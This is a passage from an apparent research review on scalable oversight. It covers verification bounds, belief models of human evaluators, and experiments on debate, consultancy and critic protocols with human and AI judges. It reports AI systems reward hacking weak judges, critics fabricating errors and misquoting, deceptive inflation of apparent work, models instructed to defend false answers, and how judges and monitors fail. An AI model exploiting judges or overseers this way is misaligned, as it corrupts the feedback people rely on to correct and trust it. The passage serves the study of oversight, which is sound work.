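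The guarantee also covers only one review of one fixed claim. If an AI system keeps revising and resubmitting a rejected schedule, each false version may have up to a 5 per cent chance of acceptance. After 14 false versions, the chance that the organiser has accepted at least one could be just over 50 per cent.

The experiments so far replace the human with a language model. In *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), one model answered a multiple-choice question and supported its answer with three to five small claims. A second model, the verifier, then accepted the answer, rejected it, or challenged the weakest claim. The researchers counted an answer as reliable if the verifier accepted it and the first model had never changed it.

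On 198 graduate-level science questions from the benchmark GPQA Diamond, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct initial answers in this way and 15 per cent of its wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues also told Sonnet to defend wrong answers. Haiku accepted 6 per cent of these, or 9 per cent when Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model.

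Haiku did worse on 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder benchmark. It accepted 32 per cent of wrong initial answers and only 25 per cent of correct ones, so its acceptance was no reason to trust an answer. A stronger pair, GPT-5.5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro as verifier, accepted 74 per cent of correct answers and 37 per cent of wrong ones. Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to choose revealing questions, which would mean a high q, or to judge the replies, which would mean a low c, but the results don't show which.

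These simulations didn't measure c for people, because no people took part. The verifier also didn't follow a prescribed check or evidence threshold, so the acceptance rates don't test the theorems. Sedoc and colleagues say that the formal guarantees don't carry over to their protocol.

Studies of people checking AI output give some idea of how high c might be, though *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) notes that little research covers how everyday users do this. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They caught 44 per cent of the errors and raised false alarms on 10 per cent of the correct assessments. The 44 per cent corresponds to c(1 − q), since an expert can miss an error either by looking in the wrong place or by misjudging what they see. If every check had these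 rates, six passes would be enough for δ = 0.05, and a true claim would survive all six about 53 per cent of the time. But these rates are averages, and an expert who misses an error once may well miss it again.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) observed both kinds of failure in 36 people who completed programming tasks with an AI agent. Some made only generic checks or failed to produce any evidence that could have revealed a defect (a high q). Others had such evidence but misinterpreted it (a low c). Participants were often highly confident while missing defects that produced no visible failure, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to either q or c.

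Zhang and colleagues expect that overseers would be more likely to carry out the check correctly if they saw the records together or had a comparison tool. That is plausible for comparing two times, but a better display may not help with harder checks. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not improve meaningfully.

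To measure the missing numbers, Zhang and colleagues propose giving people with similar expertise the same claims and total time under three conditions. One group would make a single overall check, another would make small checks using evidence supplied in advance, and a third would make small checks and request evidence as they went. Comparing the first two groups would show whether dividing the work helps, and comparing the last two would show whether dialogue adds anything. They would also record each check to distinguish slips from errors caused by missing evidence. The result would still be an average over the answers the AI happened to give, whereas c must also hold against an AI that answers accurately but arranges the records so that people misread them.

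## What the overseer already believes

A person can carry out every check correctly and still give misleading feedback, because their score depends on what they think the AI system did. Suppose an AI agent reviewing a 200-page supply contract writes a clear summary but never opens the schedules at the back. Two purchasing managers have the same values, and both would add 2 points for a clear summary and subtract 5 points for skipping the schedules. The first sees only the summary, assumes the agent read everything, and gives a score of 2. The second also sees a log of the pages the agent opened, and gives −3.

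A developer who takes both scores as ratings of what the agent did will conclude that the managers want different things. If only the first manager gives feedback, training will reward the agent for skipping the schedules. But a developer who knows what the first manager believed can treat the 2 points as a rating of an agent that read the whole contract and summarized it clearly, which makes the two scores consistent.

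*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) cites a case from 2017 in which an AI system was learning to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. People watching on video sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of the ball, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour.

### Belief models

In 2024, Lang and other colleagues studied partial observability, where the evaluator sees only part of what happens. They described a belief as a probability for each complete course of events, given what the evaluator saw, so a score is an expected value. If the first manager thinks it 90 per cent likely that the agent read the schedules, the score is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−3), or 1.5. According to Lang and Forré, this earlier work found two problems when the learned reward function uses the full record but the evaluator doesn't see all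 of it. The AI may make its work look better than it is ("deceptive inflation"), or go to needless lengths to make a good impression ("overjustification").

Lang and Forré think it unrealistic that people form probabilities over entire sequences of events. They assume instead that people think in features, such as "clear summary" or "skipped schedule". Their belief model has four parts:

- a set of features, Ω;
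- an ontology, λ, which gives the strength of each feature actually present in any possible behaviour ξ;
- a feature belief function, ε, which gives the strength of each feature that the evaluator believes is present after seeing an observation o;
- a linear space V of the values that the evaluator might attach to the features.

The evaluator's actual values, R, are unknown. They determine both the true worth of a behaviour, G, and the score that the evaluator gives to an observation, G_O:

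G(ξ) = Σ λ(ξ)(ω) · R(ω) and G_O(o) = Σ ε(o)(ω) · R(ω),

where each sum runs over the features ω in Ω. The developer looks for values in V that explain the scores given what the evaluator believed, then applies those values to what the AI actually did.

One of Lang and Forré's examples concerns computer code with four relevant features: security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. Two blocks of code are both valid and both contain a vulnerability, but the evaluator notices it only in one of them. Suppose the evaluator values validity at 3 and a vulnerability at −5. The evaluator then gives 3 points to the block with the missed vulnerability and −2 to the other. Three more blocks without vulnerabilities reveal the values of the other features. The value that a developer infers for a vulnerability depends on which blocks the evaluator scored and on whether the developer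 knows what the evaluator missed:

| Blocks with a vulnerability that the evaluator scored | Developer assumes the evaluator saw everything | Developer knows what the evaluator missed |
|---|---|---|
| Only the one where the evaluator missed it | 0 | any value fits |
| Both | −2.5 | −5 |

The −2.5 is the best compromise between two seemingly contradictory scores. With both blocks and a correct belief model, the developer recovers the right value and can also correct the misjudged block's score from 3 to −2. With only the first block, the developer can't recover the value, but can tell from the belief model that the feedback contains no information about vulnerabilities. Without the belief model, the developer would conclude from that block that the evaluator doesn't mind vulnerabilities.

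### When feedback leaves values open

Lang and Forré call this remaining uncertainty the ambiguity. It consists of the effects that changes to R would have on the true worth of the AI's possible behaviours, counting only changes that V allows and that leave all the evaluator's scores the same. If none of these changes would have any effect, the belief model is complete, and the feedback determines G.

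A model is complete if the true features of every possible behaviour are a weighted sum of the features that the evaluator believed were present in the observations. The evaluator's beliefs don't have to be right, as long as the developer knows what they are. But for the model to be complete, the evaluator must sometimes believe that each feature that can occur is present. For example, an evaluator who never recognises any vulnerability can't teach a developer how bad vulnerabilities are, however many blocks they score.

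In practice, no developer can list which features a person cares about, so Lang and Forré relax the requirement. One belief model covers another if it can reproduce every combination of scores and true worth that the other allows. If a model is complete and covers the evaluator's real one, any values in it that reproduce the scores give the right worth for every behaviour.

In one example, a hand and a button are each on one square of a two-by-two grid. The evaluator wants the hand to press when it is on the button, but sees the grid from below and can't tell the two squares in a column apart. This evaluator cares only whether the hand and button are on the same square, next to each other or diagonally opposite. The developer doesn't know this and uses a model with all sixteen arrangements, assuming only that nothing except pressing earns or loses points.

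A model that lets every arrangement have its own value covers the evaluator's beliefs but isn't complete. A bonus for pressing in one arrangement and an equal penalty for pressing in its upside-down mirror image would cancel out in every score, because the evaluator considers the two equally likely. The developer can remove this ambiguity by assuming that rotated and mirrored arrangements have the same value. A broader model is more likely to cover the evaluator's beliefs but can leave more ambiguity.

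For real tasks, Lang and Forré propose using a language model's internal representations as the features. One version of the model would process the full record of what the AI did. A second would simulate the evaluator, and would have to miss what the evaluator misses. They suggest prompting this second version to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version from the same training run. The developer would fit a linear function from the second version's representations to the human scores, then apply it to the first version's representations. Lang and Forré haven't tested this, and they describe simulating the evaluator as the most speculative part. Their theory also requires exact covering, and they leave the effect of small mismatches to future work.

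### Expecting the AI to be right

In these models, the evaluator's belief depends only on the observation. But two people can see the same answer and judge it differently because one expects the AI to be right. A developer could count what the evaluator has heard about the AI as part of the observation, but would then need to know how it affects the evaluator's belief.

In an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who talked to an unreliable language model answered hard questions better than either people or the model alone, which seemed to show that people use such a model well. *Confirmation bias* reanalysed the transcripts and found that on MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, longer conversations were associated with worse answers. People sent the model an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong. In a replication with a stronger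 model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. *Confirmation bias* suggests that people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's.

A person who answers the questions they know and accepts the model's answers to the rest can do better than either would alone, without anyone detecting an error in the model's reasoning. Suppose the person knows the answer to 30 per cent of the questions and the model is right on 70 per cent, whether or not the person knows the answer. Together they get 79 per cent right, 9 points more than the model alone. If the model improves to 95 per cent, the person adds only 1.5 points. The transcripts don't prove that people used this strategy, because nobody measured what they knew beforehand and harder questions may lead to longer conversations. On another test, about stories that people had no time to finish reading, the length of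 the conversation made no difference.

The same researchers then ran two experiments with specialised questions on which participants would rarely have such an advantage. Each question had two possible answers and came from contract law, evidence law, medicine or Lojban, a constructed language. In the first experiment, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, knowing that it was usually right. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers.

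Reading arguments for both sides made people defer less to the model. The average shift towards the model's answer would take an undecided person to 74 per cent confidence in it, compared with 83 per cent without the arguments. People who had read both sides were also right more often when the model was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. Overall, they got 73 per cent right and the other group got 69 per cent, which was not a reliable difference. The model alone got 75 per cent.

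The main experiment gave 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom more time and access to the internet. Each answered 48 questions. For each one, they recorded a first probability, saw GPT-4's answer, researched the question online for about 20 minutes and then gave a final probability. They knew that GPT-4's answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and 75 per cent were right. Half the participants also received six research questions written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer.

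The group with research questions got 73 per cent right and the group without them 74 per cent, about the same as someone who accepted every GPT-4 answer without reading it. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts considered only 39 per cent of the research questions likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. After their research, both groups were more confident than before in GPT-4's wrong answers, though their confidence rose less than it did for right answers. Confidence in wrong answers rose even among the 39 people who could earn $15 for each correct answer.

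Several participants explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. Finding nothing is some evidence that an answer is right, but its strength depends on how often such a search misses an error. Suppose a search turns up a contradiction for 20 per cent of wrong answers and, by mistake, for 5 per cent of right ones. Someone who starts out 75 per cent confident that an answer is right should rise to 78 per cent after finding nothing and fall to 43 per cent after finding a contradiction. Averaged over the wrong answers, their confidence should fall to about 71 per cent. A rise in average confidence on wrong answers suggests that people overestimated how often their searches would catch errors.

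The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, people's tendency to favour information that fits what they already believe. This is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because all the participants were told that the AI was usually right. Web pages that mislead any non-expert could have had the same effect. Testing the explanation would require giving another group the same answers with a different description of the AI's accuracy.

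### Judges with opinions on the subject

Judges may also have opinions about the subject itself. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied this in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, using COVID-19 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. They recruited 68 judges from 650 candidates. Half held views that matched the scientific consensus and half were sceptics. The judges assessed claims in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. GPT-4o argued in both, with access to reference sources, and as consultant it had to defend the false side about half the time.

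Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while accuracy in consultancy fell slightly, from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent. Rahman and colleagues report that debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and a statistically insignificant 4.7 points for sceptics. Debate raised the accuracy of both groups by about 7 points, so the difference comes from consultancy, which made mainstream judges about 7 points less accurate and sceptics 5 points more accurate.

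Before any discussion, the two groups were also almost equally accurate, with mainstream judges ahead by 2 to 4 points. A person's general outlook was therefore a poor predictor of whether they would judge a specific claim correctly. Rahman and colleagues give the example of someone who rightly believes that masks work but misjudges the claim that homemade cloth masks filter less well than surgical ones.

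The judge's first answer to the claim itself mattered much more. Their results for consultancy imply the following rates at which judges ended up on the consultant's side:

| The consultant argued for | All judges | Mainstream | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|
| the truth, and the judge already agreed | 90% | 91% | 88% |
| the truth, and the judge disagreed | 75% | 78% | 72% |
| a falsehood, and the judge already agreed | 81% | 91% | 72% |
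| a falsehood, and the judge disagreed | 51% | 61% | 39% |

Judges accepted false positions 81 per cent of the time when they already agreed with them and 51 per cent of the time when they didn't. Part of this gap may exist because claims that people misjudge at first are harder to get right later. Still, an AI system that can predict a judge's first answer could save its false claims for questions where the judge already leans the wrong way.

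Prior confidence still mattered under debate, which corrected 62 per cent of the wrong answers that judges had held with low confidence but only 33 per cent of those they had held with strong confidence. Debate led to better calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, than consultancy did. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. Debate scored 0.231. Consultancy scored 0.335, which is worse than the 0.25 that a judge with no information would get by always answering "50 per cent".

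Rahman and colleagues also gave AI judges personas that matched the human judges' backgrounds and views on COVID-19. In debates, these AI judges were right 78.5 per cent of the time, compared with 70.1 per cent for the human judges and 69.8 per cent for AI judges without personas. Rahman and colleagues see this as promising for oversight, but it is a concern for belief models, because a simulated evaluator has to make the same mistakes as the real one. The persona prompts, which resemble the prompt that Lang and Forré suggest, produced judges that made fewer mistakes than the people they were meant to imitate.

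### Specifying, training and blinding

A specification should list the beliefs the protocol relies on, such as how each AI system earns its reward, and the beliefs that should not influence the verdict, such as which answer the AI prefers. Requiring an unbiased judge is not enough, because nobody can test that requirement as it stands and the judge needs some prior beliefs. In the contract debate, for example, the judge has to believe that A searched the whole document and is trying to win.

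A specification should also say how confident a judge may be at the start. Suppose the evidence in a debate is nine times as likely if the judge's first answer is wrong as if it is right. A judge who weighs it correctly and starts 75 per cent confident in that answer drops to 25 per cent and changes their mind, but one who starts at 95 per cent drops only to 68 per cent and keeps the answer. A testable assumption would be that, for any starting confidence up to 75 per cent, the judge accepts a false claim at most 10 per cent of the time. Researchers would have to record the judge's confidence before the debate and report errors separately for judges who start out agreeing with the false claim, because an overall average hides the difference between 81 and 51 per cent.

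If judges check answers themselves, the specification must also include how often their checks miss errors and how often the judges think they do. Judges could learn to estimate this better by practising on questions with known answers and seeing how often they had missed a mistake, but none of these experiments tested such training. Advice on how to question the model and payment for correct answers were not enough for people to outperform the AI. Reading both sides made people less deferential but not reliably more accurate overall.

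Blinding is easier to enforce than training. A developer can have two copies of a model argue for assigned answers and not tell the judge which one the model would have chosen. The answer of a model that is right 75 per cent of the time is useful information, but the developer can use it after the judge has decided. Ten people in the *Confirmation bias* study researched the 48 questions without seeing any AI answer and got 73 per cent right, about the same as those who had seen one. If their errors were independent of GPT-4's, an answer on which both agreed would be right 89 per cent of the time. This group was small, and the researchers didn't assign people to it at random, so the comparison is only suggestive.

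Blinding hides the AI's answer but doesn't change the opinions a judge already holds on a subject such as COVID-19. It also fails when the judge can guess the answer. *Confirmation bias* gives the example of a judge who must decide whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to be aligned with human goals. The judge can predict that claim without seeing it, and may already lean towards believing it because the model is usually right about other things.

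## Experiments that vary what the judge knows

To test an oversight protocol, researchers need judges who know less than the AI systems, and an answer key to score the judges against. They usually have to create this knowledge gap themselves, and how they create it determines which assumption about the judges' knowledge the experiment can test.

### Three ways to create a gap

Experimenters can limit what the judge knows by hiding a text, except for the passages the debaters quote, as Michael and colleagues did with short stories. This tests whether people can draw the right conclusion from a few genuine quotations that opposing sides have chosen. Many of these judges could have answered alone if they had read the text, so the method doesn't test whether they can follow an argument that is too hard for them.

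Researchers can also use a less capable judge, typically a smaller language model, and show it everything. This tests whether the judge can carry out a check once someone points it out. In a variant from *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025), some of the AI systems that argued had a calculator and the judge did not.

The third design is sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Non-experts work with a model on questions that experts can answer, and researchers score the results against the experts' answers. For example, purchasing managers would judge the contract with AI help, and contract lawyers would supply the answer key. In an early sandwiching experiment, Bowman and colleagues (2022) had people question an unreliable model. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues note in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026)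 that sandwiching can test any oversight protocol. Because sandwiching tests all the human input at once, a poor result doesn't show which assumption failed. Sandwiching also can't reveal mistakes that the experts share.

### Early results with hidden texts and weaker judges

Parrish and colleagues reported in two 2022 papers that one or two turns of debate did not help people answer hard questions about long texts. Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023 with longer debates between people. Their judges were right 84 per cent of the time with debate, compared with 74 per cent with consultancy. Debates between copies of GPT-4 did not show the same benefit.

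*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) then found a large benefit with AI debaters. Human judges who could not see the text were right 60 per cent of the time without help and 88 per cent with debate. For AI judges, the figures were 48 and 76 per cent. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that training the debaters made judges 4 percentage points more accurate, while training consultants to persuade brought no such gain.

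These judges started without the text, so some of the benefit came simply from reading quotations. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage shrinks when judges can see the text.

A 2024 study led by Zachary Kenton, *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, included tasks in mathematics, coding and logic with nothing hidden from the AI judges. On these tasks, debate was little better than having the judge answer directly. According to Carro and colleagues, debate could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

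### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues looked for a condition that predicts when debate will help. In their protocol, a proposer solves a problem, a critic says whether it agrees and why, and a weaker AI judge decides whether the solution is correct. Neither side has to defend an answer it doesn't believe. The baseline is open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own solution without a reply. The judges saw the whole problem for all 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles.

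Elasky and colleagues scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones. If 60 per cent of answers are right, a judge who accepts every answer scores 60 per cent on accuracy but 0.375 on macro-F1. They also reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the solution itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Macro-F1, consultancy | Macro-F1, debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
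|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 0.766 | 0.906 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 0.615 | 0.773 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.692 | 0.833 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.777 | 0.791 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.741 | 0.739 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped the first three pairs, in which the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only when both conditions hold. This result is tentative because it rests on five pairs. Both conditions also failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show how much each matters.

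In Zhang and colleagues' terms, a good critic lowers the false-pass bound q by pointing the judge to the faulty line of code, but the execution reliability c still depends on the judge.

A June 2026 update to *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added mathematics problems and reported how judges perform when the critic is wrong. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall, roughly the share of cases it labelled correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Part of the drop may be because critics make more mistakes on harder questions. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges are mostly "rubber stamping" the critic's view, even though they are instructed to check it.

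The mathematics results also show that comparing debate only with consultancy can make debate look better than it is. For the gpt-oss pair, macro-F1 was 0.682 with consultancy, 0.746 with debate, and 0.750 when the judge saw only the proposed solution. For this pair, debate avoided the harm done by one-sided advocacy but did not improve on showing the judge the solution alone.

A commenter objected that macro-F1 favours judges who accept and reject equally often, even if they are guessing. Elasky and colleagues replied with plain accuracies. Debate raised accuracy by about 11 points for both logic pairs, 8 points for the larger Qwen pair on code, and 1 point for each of the other two code pairs.

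In the pairs that benefited, judges gave the same verdict with or without rebuttals in 94 to 99 per cent of cases. A single independent critique therefore produced nearly all of the benefit, at least on problems where one counterexample can settle the question. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also found no benefit from extra turns, and suggest that their questions may have been too simple to need them.

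### People and AI systems judging the same topics

Carro and colleagues compared human and AI judges on ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). For each topic, they wrote ten pairs of statements, each with one true and one false. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for assigned statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. Each of the 507 human participants took part in only one session. About half started with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a false one.

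Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, a statistically significant gain. With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. In another group, judges read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a related one. Their accuracy was 58.4 per cent, up from 50.6 per cent beforehand, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The evidence that debate beats consultancy is weaker than these changes suggest. Judges in the debate group started 10 points lower, so they had more room to improve. The percentages correspond to 92 people in the debate group and 80 in consultancy, and the final difference of 9 points could be due to chance in groups that small. The debate group's final accuracy was also low enough that 92 people flipping coins would match or beat it about 9 per cent of the time.

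Confidence helped identify which verdicts to rely on. Among people who had read a debate about the statement they judged, 61.3 per cent were right overall, compared with 75 per cent of those who reported a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. A developer could use only the confident verdicts, but would have to discard nearly three quarters of all verdicts.

Carro and colleagues also combined people's individual verdicts into group votes. Before the debate, majority voting was right 43.1 per cent of the time and confidence-weighted voting 45.8 per cent. After the debate, these figures rose to 62.5 and 65.3 per cent. Most of this gain came from the debate rather than the voting, since individuals were right about 61 per cent of the time after it. When people discussed the debate in groups of two to four, their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent. Discussing it with two AI systems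 instead of other people brought no significant gain either.

The AI judges behaved differently. Without any implanted beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85.3 per cent of the time before the debate and 78.9 per cent after it. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, and accuracy changed little for the other three proprietary models. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent.

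Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information. The larger models had probably met the relevant facts in training, so debate gave them little new information. To make the AI judges more comparable to people, the researchers told them to hold either a correct or a false general belief. Among judges given the false belief, debate lowered Sonnet's accuracy from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent and raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent. The researchers told judges both to keep to their assigned perspective and to revise it if they heard strong reasons, so these results may partly reflect which instruction each model prioritized.

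The experiments with AI panels are preliminary. When three copies of Sonnet had to reach agreement, accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent. Most of the loss came from panels where two of the three had started with the correct belief. In panels of three that didn't have to agree, outnumbered judges gave up a right answer 25.8 per cent of the time but switched from a wrong answer to the right one only 17.7 per cent of the time. In panels of seven drawn from different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. But those judges also had different personas, so the benefit may not have come from mixing the models. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven brought no reliable gain.

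### Consultants that settle their own disagreements

Two AI consultants can talk each other into a wrong answer, just as an outnumbered judge may give in to a wrong majority. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* reports a test of a protocol whose designers knowingly accepted this risk. Two different models answer a question independently. If they disagree, they spend up to five turns looking for the crux, the specific premise or step on which they differ, and either may adopt the other's answer. The judge then reads the exchange.

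The test used 620 expert-level questions that exactly one consultant had initially answered correctly. Two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, served as judges.

| What the judge saw | Average judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question only | 19.6% |
| Both consultants arguing independently | 57.0% |
| A debate between fixed positions | 49.2% |
| An attempt to resolve the disagreement | 62.1% |

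A judge who picks one of the two consultants' answers at random would be right half the time, so the debates barely helped these judges choose the right one. Collaboration did better, though mainly because of the consultants, who ended up agreeing at least 96 per cent of the time. Where the researchers counted the judge's decisions, the judge adopted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases, which confirms the paper's assumption that the judge follows a consensus.

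In each pair, the same consultant was more accurate on all three sets of questions. Always accepting that consultant's first answer would have been simpler and slightly more accurate, at 64.6 per cent. Only one pair of consultants was tested with judges of different abilities. For that pair, collaboration beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judge, but debate led by about 3 points with the stronger ones. The protocol also assumes that the consultants reason in good faith. If both had the same reason to mislead, a judge who accepts whatever they agree on would offer no protection.

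### Why accuracy can be the wrong measure

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that judge accuracy is the wrong way to compare protocols. In a protocol they call OpenTrust, the AI chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. If the AI is right 95 per cent of the time, so is the judge. But the judge provides no oversight, because it would believe a lie just as readily.

They also object to the usual baselines. A judge without the hidden text has less information than a judge who has read a debate about it, so we learn little about the protocol by comparing the two. In consultancy with assigned answers, the judge hears only the wrong side half the time, so hearing both sides should be expected to work better.

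Their alternative is the agent score difference, which measures how much more the AI gains from arguing for the truth than from arguing for a falsehood:

ASD = log p_true − log p_false.

Here, p_true is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after an AI argues for it, and p_false is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after an AI argues for that answer. If the judge believes a truthful AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the score difference is about 0.29. In OpenTrust both probabilities are 1, so the score difference is zero. In a debate where identical debaters speak simultaneously, the judge sees the same exchange whichever debater is labeled the agent, so the score difference measures much the same thing as accuracy.

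Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues demonstrated the measure on 100 school mathematics questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Debate gave truth the largest advantage. Consultancy gave it a smaller advantage than rewarding the AI for matching the opinion the judge already held. The researchers suspect that being able to question the consultant made this judge easier to mislead. The experiment was small, and it relied on models that lied when told to, which may lie less skilfully than models that learned to lie in training.

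The better measure depends on how a developer uses the verdict. A company that wants to know whether its contract requires notice, and doesn't plan to train the AI, needs accuracy. A developer who trains on the verdicts needs to know whether lies score higher than the truth, and an average score difference can hide cases where they do. Suppose the truth scores higher on 95 of 100 questions and lies score higher on the other five. The average may favor the truth, but training can still teach the AI to lie on those five.

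### Training debaters against a judge

Kenton and colleagues tested what happens when an AI system trains on a weaker judge's verdicts. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. They had the right answers but used them only to measure progress. In the baseline, one copy of the model, Alice, solved a problem and the judge scored the solution. In debate, a second copy, Bob, criticised Alice's solution, and the judge's votes determined how Alice and Bob split the reward.

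In the baseline, Alice's reward kept rising while the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Alice's accuracy improved at first and then declined because she had learned to exploit the judge's errors, which is known as reward hacking. With Bob's criticism, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy held up. Her accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent with debate and 72.6 per cent without, while training directly on the right answers reached 77.3 per cent. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the 2-point gain, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

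But Bob also learned to exploit the judge. Without a word limit, his criticisms grew longer and he won almost every debate. The main experiments therefore limited him to 50, 100 or 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think that players trained through debate will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. However, a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

Bob's default instructions described him as an "Honest Broker" who should confirm correct solutions. He conceded often early in training but rarely later, because only attacking Alice's solution earned him a reward. A judge who knew his instructions but not his reward would trust him too much. What a judge needs to know about a debater can therefore change during training even if the prompt stays the same.

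A separate experiment tested whether a critic could convince the judge of what the critic knew. Bob, the critic, learned to classify Alice's solutions accurately when rewarded for doing so, but he improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the right verdict. The judge may have been too hard to persuade or its feedback too noisy, so even a knowledgeable and well-motivated critic may not be enough to secure the right verdict.

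The judge was easier to mislead when its reasoning was restricted further. Bob made up errors and misquoted Alice, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable, although her replies were unnecessary with the standard judge. The finding that rebuttals add little may therefore not apply to judges who can't check claims for themselves.

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research Update: RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking*, found that a critic came to dominate in a similar way. It learned to condemn every solution in strong language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones, even as the solutions kept improving. They did only one training run for each protocol, but the result shows that a judge's accuracy can fall while the work under review gets better.

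An experiment without training also suggests that a critic can counter a proposer's exploitation of the judge. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, generated up to 20 solutions to each of ten coding questions and selected those that did best with the judge. With a lone judge, this selection made solutions more persuasive but less accurate, and adding a critic removed the effect.

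### When an AI judge can stand in for a person

Researchers often use AI judges because they are much cheaper than human ones. Carro and colleagues analysed 507 human decisions and more than 75,000 AI decisions. If the finished protocol will also use an AI judge, such experiments test that judge directly. If people will judge, the results apply to them only if the AI responds to debates as people do.

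In the hidden-text experiment by Khan and colleagues, debate raised accuracy by 28 points for both human and AI judges, and humans were 12 points more accurate with and without debate. AI judges were a reasonable substitute for humans in measuring the benefit of debate there, probably because neither had read the text, but their error rate would have overstated how often humans make mistakes.

On the science topics, the models started out knowing far more than the people did. Implanting beliefs reduced that difference but didn't make the models react like people. Debate raised people's overall accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent but lowered Sonnet's from 52.3 to 50.8 per cent. Fairly similar final accuracy can therefore hide opposite reactions to the same kind of debate. In the COVID-19 study by Rahman and colleagues, AI judges with human-like personas were more accurate than the people they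 imitated.

Researchers could test whether an AI judge is a suitable stand-in for people in a particular protocol by giving both the same debates and comparing their answers before and after each one. The AI judge should make mistakes on the same questions as people and change its answers in response to the same arguments. But a match on ordinary debates may not last through training, because debaters learn the weaknesses of the judge they train against. Kenton and colleagues caution that their judge and debaters had similar designs and training data, so people overseeing a much more capable system may fail in different ways. For example, people might see through Bob's long criticisms but believe a misquotation that the standard AI judge would have checked.

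## Stating what an overseer knows in epistemic logic

Experiments measure how often judges reach the right verdict, but they seldom show what a judge would have to know to be sure of it. Epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge, can express this. In epistemic logic, a person knows a fact if it is true in every situation the person can't rule out. *SIGACT News Logic Column 10* gives the example of someone who knows that Alice is a murderer because she is one in every world that person considers possible, and notes that this assumes the person isn't hallucinating.

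### Runs and points

For protocols, which unfold over time, computer scientists use the runs-and-systems model developed by Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and colleagues. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995), in *Reasoning About Knowledge*, give the standard textbook account. The model has four parts:

- A participant's local state is all the information the participant has at a given moment. For a judge, this might be the text on the screen.
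- A global state combines the local states of all participants with the state of everything else that matters, such as the full contract.
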